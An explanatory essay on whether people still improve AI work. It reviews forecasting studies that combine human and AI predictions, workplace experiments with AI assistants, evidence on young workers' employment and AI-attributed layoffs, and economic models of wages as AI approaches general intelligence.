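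### Adjusting a company's forecast

In many companies, software predicts sales and a planner then changes the figure. The change improves the forecast only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as the software's error, so there is less room to improve a forecast that is already close. If the software predicts that a bakery will sell 100 loaves and it sells 120, any figure between 100 and 140 would have been more accurate. If the bakery sells 102, only a figure between 100 and 104 would have been.

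A planner who knows that a street festival will bring crowds past the shop has good reason to make a large change to the software's forecast. Small adjustments made on a hunch make forecasts worse on average, because about half go in the wrong direction and some of the rest overshoot. The more accurate the software, the easier it is to overshoot.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) summarises two studies of real retailers. In a large field experiment, human input improved long-term demand forecasts in stable markets, while automation did best on short-term forecasts in uncertain ones. The festival example might suggest the opposite. Perhaps people overreact to noise in uncertain markets.

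The other study looked at bakeries that used AI to predict the next day's sales. Their forecasts became more accurate and they threw less away, but they also sold less. One possible reason is that a shop that bakes exactly as much as it expects to sell will run out on roughly half of all days. Baking extra may therefore be sensible, even if the baker's forecast is poor.

### Scoring a probability

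Forecasting tournaments usually ask for probabilities, and the standard measure of their accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the bank cuts rates and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

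Combining two imperfect forecasts can produce a better forecast than either alone. Suppose one forecaster gives every event in a set a 60% chance, another gives every event a 90% chance, and 75% of the events happen. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.75 × 0.4² + 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.21.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2100 |
| 90% | 0.2100 |
| Average of the two, 75% | 0.1875 |

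The average is perfectly calibrated because one forecaster was too low and the other too high by the same amount. If the second forecaster had said 70%, both would have been too low, and their average of 65% would have scored 0.1975, worse than the second forecaster's own 0.19.

### Adding AI to human forecasts

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on forecasting with an AI assistant. The researchers asked 991 people online to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of commercial flights on the last day of 2023. Two groups had assistants based on GPT-4 Turbo. One assistant was told to reason like a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), and the other to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before. A control group had a weaker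 chatbot that gave no forecasts.

Forecasting errors were 24% smaller than the control group's among people with the good assistant and 28% smaller among people with the deliberately bad one. The difference between the two assistants could easily be chance, and it depends on one question about Bitcoin. Without that question, the reductions were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one.

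Oddly, even the bad assistant helped. When the researchers asked it directly about the number of flights, its answer was 46% too high, yet the people who used it made smaller errors on that question than either other group. These users may have ignored its worst answers, or got better ones by talking with it. Schoenegger and colleagues did not score the assistants' own forecasts on the same scale as people's, so the experiment is evidence of augmentation only.

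A formula can also combine people's forecasts with a model's. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that searched for news articles and used language models to weigh them. They tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms and compared its forecasts with those of the crowd, the combined forecasts of each platform's users.

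| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AI system | 0.179 |
| Crowd | 0.149 |
| Both, with four times as much weight on the crowd | 0.146 |

The combination showed synergy, but it improved on the crowd by only 2%. It also scored best in every subset of questions that Halawi and colleagues examined, such as those on which the crowd was unsure.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, worked out when a less accurate forecaster can help a more accurate one. Let g be the better forecast, f the other forecast and y the outcome. The combination starts at g and moves a fraction λ of the way towards f. The best value of λ is

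λ = − average of (f − g)(g − y) ÷ average of (f − g)²

This is positive if f tends to be higher than g when g is too low and lower than g when g is too high, even if f is less accurate overall.

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether language models could improve existing forecasts on 4,974 questions, where the forecasts came from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. The best of four models, working without web search, had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts. Adding the models still improved those forecasts by 3.35%. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was similar but could have been due to chance.

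The models helped less on questions where more people had taken part. The best combination gave the models a weight of about 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Adding the models also helped only about half as much when they were given the existing forecast before making their own.

In both studies the human forecasts were usually more accurate, and adding the less accurate machine forecasts improved them slightly. The formula works the same way when the AI is more accurate, so people could still improve its forecasts. But the models' forecasts got less weight when the crowds grew, and if that pattern also holds in reverse, human forecasts will get less weight as the AI gets better.

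### How close are the best bots to the best people?

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals since 2024. A negative score means the professionals did better.

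| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Through the first four tournaments, the bots showed no clear sign of catching up. Nearly all of the gap then disappeared between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and the last two results are statistical ties.

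The best individual professionals are still ahead of the best individual bots. In summer 2026, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. However, luck affects individual rankings more than team comparisons.

People took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines, in spring 2026, and an AI came third (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). In September, AI systems took the top two places for the first time, the news agency AFP reported the following month in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

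The Cup is less rigorous than the team comparison. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, despite working with a company that enters an AI forecaster. De Neufville wrote a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people, but now thinks they are close. The essay also notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Some of the "people" the AI systems beat were therefore probably human-AI teams.

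A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The following month, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had reached that level by July 2026.

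The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

The AI scores also don't cleanly measure AI working alone, because some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and the systems see the market price before they answer. *The copier line*, a critical analysis, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. Much of a system's good score on these questions may therefore come from the traders' forecasts. Some of those traders are now machines too. Alexander met a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on one market in seven months.

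Good Judgment, a company that provides clients with superforecasters' predictions, also disputes the finding of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, while superforecasters can leave theirs unchanged when the news means little. It also says that AI has not matched its forecasters in client work, though it concedes that the sample is small. The company has an obvious interest in the answer. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it favors "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". Contests between people and AI can't show whether the combination works better than AI alone.

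### Would people improve the best bots?

Metaculus could test whether people still improve machine forecasts using data it already has, by averaging the professionals' and the bots' forecasts on each question and scoring the result. Its spring report only compares the professional team with the bot team.

That report does contain some hints that a mixed team could do well. The professionals had the better score on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. The bots were ahead by 3.5 points on questions that asked for a number, and behind by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice ones. A mixed team could try giving the numerical questions to the bots and the rest to the professionals. However, the comparison included only 21 numerical questions and nine multiple-choice ones, so the pattern may not last.

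The most direct recent test of whether people with AI forecast better than AI alone is a small pilot study by Ming (2026), *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. Students and other adults in Berkeley, California, worked in groups of three on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each person entered their own forecasts. Some groups could use one of four language models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming then sorted the people in these groups into three types by how they had used the AI. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100.

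| Who made the forecast | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who worked through the question with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, slightly better than people without it and far worse than the AI alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess would have done better by answering 50% every time. Their guesses may have shaped their questions, so that the AI's replies made them more confident in a mistaken guess.

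The nine people whom Ming calls "Cyborgs" had a better average than any of the four models. Ming's notes suggest that they explored what could upset the likely outcome and what the market might be missing, while the AI handled the parts that depended on data. They scored higher than the other AI users on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other points of view.

But there were only nine of these people, and Ming identified them afterwards. Their lead over the average AI score narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the two best models, at 4.6, came closer to them than the average did. The questions were also live on a public market, so anyone who looked up the price could have scored about 3.5. Ming does not say whether participants could do this. A larger experiment that randomly assigns people to different ways of working would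 be much more informative, and Ming is preparing a replication.

How much people could add depends on their accuracy and on how closely their errors correlate with the machine's. If two forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts multiplies their Brier score by (1 + r) ÷ 2, where r is the correlation between their errors. If one is less accurate, giving it positive weight can help only if its Brier score is less than 1 ÷ r² times the other's.

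| Error correlation | Gain from averaging equally good forecasters | How much worse one can be and still help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 300% |
| 0.80 | 10% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.96 | 2% | 9% |

The last row uses the correlation Byun and Wilder found between people's errors and GPT-5's on forecasting questions. If the same correlation held between the professionals and the best bots, averaging the two teams' forecasts now would improve the score by about 2%. Once the professionals' Brier score was about 9% worse than the bots', adding their forecasts would no longer help. The real correlation could be lower, since professionals may notice things that ordinary forecasters miss. Halawi and colleagues' system was 20% worse than the crowd and still improved the crowd's forecasts, which implies a correlation below about 0.91 between the system's errors and the crowd's.

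To be worth adding to a team of AI models, a human forecaster also has to contribute something that another model wouldn't. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many leading models make very similar forecasts, so asking more of them adds little. The best combinations used models that were accurate but different from one another. xAI's Grok 4 contributed more than most because its forecasts were less like the others'. The highest-placed bot with public code in the spring tournament included Grok for the same reason.

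People's private information is less useful in forecasting than in medicine, because most of the evidence about elections or interest rates is public. De Neufville estimates that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. For one question, an AI forecaster read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. These systems still can't read some web pages that people can, but developers can probably fix that.

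People may have more to offer before the forecasting starts. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, reports that elaborate methods, including some borrowed from human forecasters, often didn't help. It speculates that people could still play a significant role in interpreting the questions. This resembles the old proposal to let people choose the facts and a formula combine them, but nobody in the study tested the idea against a bot that interprets the question by itself.

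## What do workplaces and labour markets show so far?

Most paid work has no outcome as clear as an election result, so employers usually judge AI by whether their staff do better with it than without it. Researchers running experiments in firms have mostly made the same comparison. The best-known experiments found gains for workers who had AI, which shows augmentation, but none included a group in which the AI worked alone, so they can't show synergy, which requires workers with AI to outperform the AI alone.

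### Help for beginners in customer support

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer was introducing an AI assistant. The assistant, trained on millions of transcripts of service requests, suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the employer introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting.

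Legge (2025), in a summary for Stanford's business school, reports that agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour, and that new and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports that the most skilled and experienced agents gained little or nothing, and that fewer agents quit. The assistant may have passed on to beginners what experienced agents already knew.

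Suppose a beginner resolves 2 issues an hour and a veteran resolves 3. If an AI assistant raises the beginner's output by 34% and leaves the veteran's unchanged, the beginner goes from 67% of the veteran's output to 89%. This helps beginners but gives the employer less reason to pay extra for experience. Acemoglu and colleagues' hypothetical tool for untrained aircraft technicians would have the same effect.

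The employer also needs about 12% fewer hours of work, on average, to handle the same number of issues (1 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 0.88). Cheaper support is unlikely to increase the number of issues much, because that depends mainly on how many customers have problems.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which 77% of the customer-service agents surveyed agreed that an AI's suggestions made them faster, and 64% agreed that the suggestions were good. Agents can often tell whether they are working faster, but they can't see how the AI would have done without them. A firm deciding today whether to let AI answer customers alone would need to compare its agents with a current AI, since an assistant from 2023 or earlier might have done badly at this.

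### One person with AI or two without

Procter & Gamble, which makes household and personal-care products, usually develops new product ideas in small teams that combine research and commercial staff. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which these employees spent a day in an online workshop in mid-2024, working on real problems from their own business units.

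The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Several independent evaluators judged the proposals. The version published in 2026, also called *The Cybernetic Teammate*, covers 791 participants.

People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, research staff tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, both groups' proposals were more balanced, so the AI supplied some of what a colleague from the other department would have contributed. People also reported more positive emotions with AI.

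This result is better for the person with the AI than for the colleague. A company that wanted the same number of proposals, at the same quality, could get them from half as many people. The experiment can't show whether a company would do that or ask for twice as many proposals instead.

The published version suggests that human judgement is still valuable for choosing between ideas, because AI improved people's ideas more than their choices. However, no group let the AI both generate the ideas and choose between them. The researchers could easily have added one by giving the AI the same problems and mixing its proposals in with the others for the evaluators. Four authors worked for Procter & Gamble, which had also given money to Harvard Business School, although the researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance.

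### Skills that last as long as the tool

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether AI lets people do work they have never learned. They gave data-science problems to consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had no coding experience. One group received ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training on it. The other received training in Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and similar public resources. The researchers then assigned each consultant two of three 90-minute tasks.

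The researchers scored the work against that of the firm's data scientists, who did the same tasks without AI. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than consultants without it in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction. ChatGPT users who could already code a little did as well as the data scientists in coding and statistics, but scored far below them in prediction.

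The paper's headline count is 573 consultants, but 986 took part in the experiment and only 487 handed in work on the tasks. If access to ChatGPT affected who dropped out, the true gains could be larger or smaller than reported.

The consultants' contribution was necessary only because the researchers and OpenAI had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could not solve them by itself. A current model might be able to solve them alone.

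Afterwards, the consultants answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and those who had used it did no better than the others. A few hours is very little time to learn data science, so this is weak evidence about what people would learn over a year. The more worrying result for human-AI teams is that the consultants who had used ChatGPT were worse than the others at guessing which problems it could solve. They had come to trust it too much, which could make them less likely to catch its mistakes.

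### Fewer jobs for young workers

Experiments inside a firm can't show whether other firms will hire the workers it no longer needs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for AI's effects on employment in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and the August 2026 version of the paper includes data through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

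Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025.

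Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job losses. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6% in the whole sample.

Employers hired fewer young people in exposed occupations but did not dismiss more of them. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of pay in these occupations.

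Employment growth also varied with how people used AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its model Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Where having Claude do the task was one standard deviation more common, young workers' employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower. Where people more often used Claude for help, employment growth was about 2 percentage points higher for workers aged 41 to 49, with no clear difference for young workers. This resembles what Autor and colleagues found when they compared augmenting and automating patents.

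### Could something else explain the gap?

The comparison with older workers rules out some other explanations. If demand for accountants had collapsed, experienced accountants should have suffered too. But a general slowdown in hiring hurts people looking for their first job the most, so the age comparison alone can't rule that out.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations again, using firms with records going back to 2018 and adjusting for other differences between the occupations.

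| Adjusted for | Gap in young workers' employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, explain almost none of the gap. Education may explain half of it, and with all three adjustments the remaining gap could be due to chance. But the education adjustment is hard to interpret. It is appropriate if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, since that has nothing to do with AI. However, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

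Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Young workers' employment in them, relative to the least exposed occupations, rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level and then fell by about 30. It was roughly back at the 2018–19 level by November 2022 but kept falling for more than three years, so the end of the boom could explain only the first 13 points or so of the fall.

The gap may well be smaller nationally than in the ADP sample. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in that sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey figure could be zero. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration. Some young people whom ADP's clients didn't hire may have found similar work elsewhere.

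Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They cite Tucker's 2026 study of government employment records, which found a similar pattern by age and industry.

### Danish firms with and without chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on who was using AI, which the American study lacked. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, law and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

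Humlum and Vestergaard then compared how chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation had fared since November 2022, and how workplaces that encouraged chatbots had fared against those that did not. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers did not, but the same gap existed before ChatGPT. Following the same people over time, they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who reported saving more than an hour a day.

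Denmark has also lost early-career jobs in several exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not lose more of them than other workplaces. Early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points in the exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of that fall, or about a quarter.

Chatbots did change people's work. Among users whose employers had taken steps to promote chatbots, about 17% reported entirely new tasks, such as checking the AI's output or fitting it into the way the office works. Some teachers who had never used a chatbot now spent time detecting homework written by one. These new tasks are examples of the reinstatement that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, but they had not yet measurably raised pay. More than a third of the new AI-related work was checking quality and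 compliance, and the need for it could shrink as AI makes fewer mistakes.

In the most encouraging Danish result, chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. AI may have helped them do work they had not trained for. But people also change occupation because they have found a better-paid job, so AI may not have caused the extra growth.

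### Why the two studies can both be right

The American study compares occupations, while the Danish study compares AI users and non-users within an occupation, so they can give different answers. Suppose half of the accounting firms in a country use AI, and something reduces the number of junior accountants by 10%. Employment in other occupations doesn't change.

| What happened | Juniors at firms with AI | Juniors at firms without AI | Effect found by comparing firms | Effect found by comparing occupations |
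|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces juniors where firms use it | −20% | 0% | −20% | −10% |
| All firms hire less because they expect AI to do the work | −10% | −10% | 0% | −10% |
| A recession hits accounting | −10% | −10% | 0% | −10% |

The Danish results are strong evidence against the first row, at least up to the end of 2024. Neither method can distinguish the second row from the third, although AI causes the job losses in only one of them. Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI and wider economic conditions as possible causes of the Danish decline.

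The researchers give several reasons to think that AI had little effect on people who did not use it. For example, 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay. But everyone surveyed already worked in one of the 11 occupations, so a graduate whom no law firm had hired, for example, would not have received the questionnaire.

The Danish records also stop 18 months before the American ones, and the American gap kept growing during those months. Most of the Danish respondents were using chatbots that answered questions or drafted text, and systems that can carry out longer jobs by themselves could have quite different effects. A Danish study with records from 2026 would be very informative.

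The evidence so far does not support the labour claim for young people in occupations exposed to AI, whose employment has fallen while their pay has stayed about the same. It supports the claim better for experienced workers in occupations where people use AI mainly for help. The evidence is also compatible with AI having had little effect on either group.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

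Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month, according to the Fortune article *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The count includes only job cuts that a company announced and attributed to AI. It leaves out jobs that a company never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. If AI has reduced employment mainly by slowing hiring, as the ADP records suggest, a count of layoffs misses most of the effect. Goldman's own model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026.

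The count can also be too high. A chief executive who hired too many people may prefer to attribute job cuts to AI, which sounds forward-looking, than to admit a mistake. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI, not because AI can do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks announced job cuts, said in April that AI was replacing "the money for those roles", whether or not it was replacing individual jobs.

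How often employers blame AI for job cuts seems to depend on more than what AI can do. By Challenger's count, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. A change in AI's abilities can't explain a 97% drop in five months. One large announcement can dominate a month's total, and companies can change the reasons they give.

Lichtenberg compares the layoffs with another Goldman estimate, that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. For electricians and steelworkers, AI is currently a complement in the economists' sense, because more spending on AI raises demand for their labour. But subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give AI's net effect, because the layoff figure is a partial count of cuts announced over three and a half years, while the construction figure is an estimate of how far employment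 stands above a trend. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished.

Goldman sees signs of weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. In August, it called the effects on hiring "clearly visible" but limited to a narrow set of industries and workers, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. Only a quarter of American workplaces used AI by late 2026, so effects on the whole economy are likely to be small at this stage even if AI eventually replaces many workers.

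The number of layoffs in a growing economy may also understate how many jobs employers could already do without. Goldman found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, and they may do so again.

### How much do people still do at AI companies?

AI companies know their systems well and use them heavily, so what people still add may become clear there earlier than in other workplaces. But the companies' figures for how much of the work people do seem to conflict.

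In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code its staff contributed in September. In October, Google DeepMind said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

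All three figures could describe the same team. Suppose a team completes 100 pieces of work in a month, in four different ways.

| How the team did the work | Pieces | AI wrote it | AI led it | A person steered or contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 8 | No | No | Yes |
| A person directed the AI, which wrote it | 66 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The AI led, and a person corrected its course | 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
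| The AI did it without help | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |

This team could truthfully report that AI wrote 92% of its work and led 26% of it, and that 88% of the work needed a person. The real companies also measured different things. DeepMind counted code changes, while Anthropic's estimate covers research and development more broadly, including deciding which experiment to run. Anthropic's figure depends on ratings by its own models, which may use too loose a standard for what counts as leading.

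Anthropic's estimate is therefore a poor measure of how often people were involved, because staff supervised even the work that Claude led. It is more useful for measuring change. If the ratings are roughly consistent over time, people handed over the lead in about a quarter of the work within six months. They may not hand over the rest as quickly, since the easiest work to hand over probably went first.

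People were still involved in 88% of changes, according to DeepMind, but a brief instruction counts the same as a day of careful redesign. Their share of the effort could be much smaller than 88%. Their share of the important work could also be larger, if the 12% of changes that AI handled alone were mostly routine fixes.

Neither figure shows that people made the work better. A change counts as needing a person whether an engineer improved it by steering the AI away from a bad design or made it worse by insisting on a familiar but slower method. The companies could test whether steering helps by letting the AI finish a random sample of low-risk changes alone and checking whether they work as well as the low-risk changes that people steered.

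## Would general-purpose AI leave people anything to add?

At leading AI companies in 2026, people still steered most of the work, but AI led a growing share of it. If AI keeps taking over tasks, people may eventually run out of tasks to move to.

Barnett (2025) notes in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that average wages rose through two centuries of automation, and that most economists concluded that automation usually creates at least as many opportunities as it destroys. But Barnett argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people can, could break this pattern.

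The argument has four premises:

1. When machines took over people's work in the past, people kept their value by moving to tasks that machines could not do.
2. General-purpose AI will be able to do those tasks too.
3. It will learn new tasks about as fast as they appear.
4. Employers will use it wherever it does the work well enough for less money.

If all four are true, people who lose their work to AI will have no other work to move into. For this to happen, AI only has to be good enough and cheaper, not better than people at everything.

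Young women who could no longer become telephone operators became typists, which fits the premise about the past. The replies rarely dispute that premise and instead deny some part of the other three.

| Reply | What it denies | Would a person improve the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power will stay scarce | That AI will be cheaper | Not necessarily |
| Some work will stay too hard for AI | That AI will be able to do it | Yes |
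| Customers want a person | That AI can supply the same thing | Yes, for those customers |
| The law requires a person | That employers will be free to use AI | Not necessarily |
| Organisations change slowly | That employers will switch soon | Not necessarily |
| Developers can build AI that helps experts | That AI will work without people | Yes, while it needs the expert |

The last column separates reasons to think people would improve the work from reasons to think employers would merely keep them. Someone who keeps a job because their employer is slow to change still has an income, but this isn't evidence that people would improve the work.

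A similar argument counts directly against the performance claim. People can correct a machine when they have information it lacks or make different mistakes. But a general-purpose AI can get some of that information by questioning a patient or reading a doctor's notes, and a second model can catch some of the first one's mistakes. To improve on the two models, a person would have to know something neither could find out, or recognise when both were wrong.

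### Wages that rise before they fall

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change as machines approach AGI. They divide work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing a slide and noticing that a student looks confused. They rank these tasks by how much computing power each requires, and assume that machines master harder and harder ones.

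Korinek and Suh assume, but do not test, that new jobs are new combinations of old tasks. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it. If this is true of new jobs in general, a machine that can do all the old tasks can also do the new jobs, and reinstatement no longer protects workers.

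They also assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so doing more of one helps little without more of the rest. The tasks that machines can't do therefore limit growth, and the people who do them earn good wages.

The table applies their formula to an invented economy with 10 workers and 90 machines. Each machine does as much as one worker in any task it can do.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage per worker | Workers' share of income |
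|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 36 | 3.24 | 90% |
| 70% | 69 | 4.31 | 62% |
| 80% | 90 | 3.24 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 100 | 1.00 | 10% |

At first, automation raises wages because it lets people concentrate on the tasks that limit output. Once more than about 70% of tasks are automated, wages fall as people crowd into the few that are left. At 90%, the 10 workers are enough for the remaining tenth, so another worker is worth no more than another machine.

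In this model, wages have more than quadrupled by the time machines can do 70% of tasks, but automating the next 20% is bad for workers. An economist looking back from the 70% point would see only the gains, and might well conclude that automation was good for workers. The model predicts that wages rise at first whether or not a collapse follows, so we can't use past wage growth under automation to tell which future to expect.

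Investment can keep the wage from falling for a time. With 190 machines instead of 90, the wage would be 3.61 when machines can do 90% of tasks. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 1 however many machines there are.

They simulated four scenarios.

| Scenario | Tasks machines learn | What happens to wages |
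|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, but never all | Collapse, then recover from about the ninth year |

With the model's starting values, a collapse cuts wages to about 36% of their initial level. In the baseline AGI scenario, output growth then settles at 18% a year, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

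These scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts. Their timelines of 20 and five years come from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate of when AGI would arrive. Hinton had earlier expected AI to make radiologists unnecessary. The scenarios differ mainly in whether human tasks can become complex without limit. There may well be a limit, since the brain's computing capacity is finite, but law or custom could still keep some tasks for people.

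Two extensions change the outlook in opposite directions. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even under business as usual, peaking after about 10 years in a simulation where this resource earns 10% of income. But if AI also does research, better technology can make human work more productive again, and wages can recover even while labour's share of income shrinks.

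### Work that is not worth automating

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies the long run, assuming that the supply of computing power grows without limit and that AI with enough computing power can do any kind of work. This includes physical work, because computers can control machines.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy, moving goods and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, crafts, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

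In Restrepo's model, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, since a fixed number of people can't expand it indefinitely. People may still do some supplementary work without AI. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work isn't important enough to automate. Restrepo more cautiously calls it an "intriguing possibility" that AI will never take over much of today's work.

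Even if that happens, the work may not pay well. Employers leave such work to people only as long as they cost less than the computing power that would replace them, so the cost of that computing power is the most workers can earn, even if AI never does their particular job.

Suppose it would take 100 units of computing power to replace everyone's work, and each unit produces one unit of output.

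| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Output grows fiftyfold and total wages stay the same. All the growth goes to the owners of computing power.

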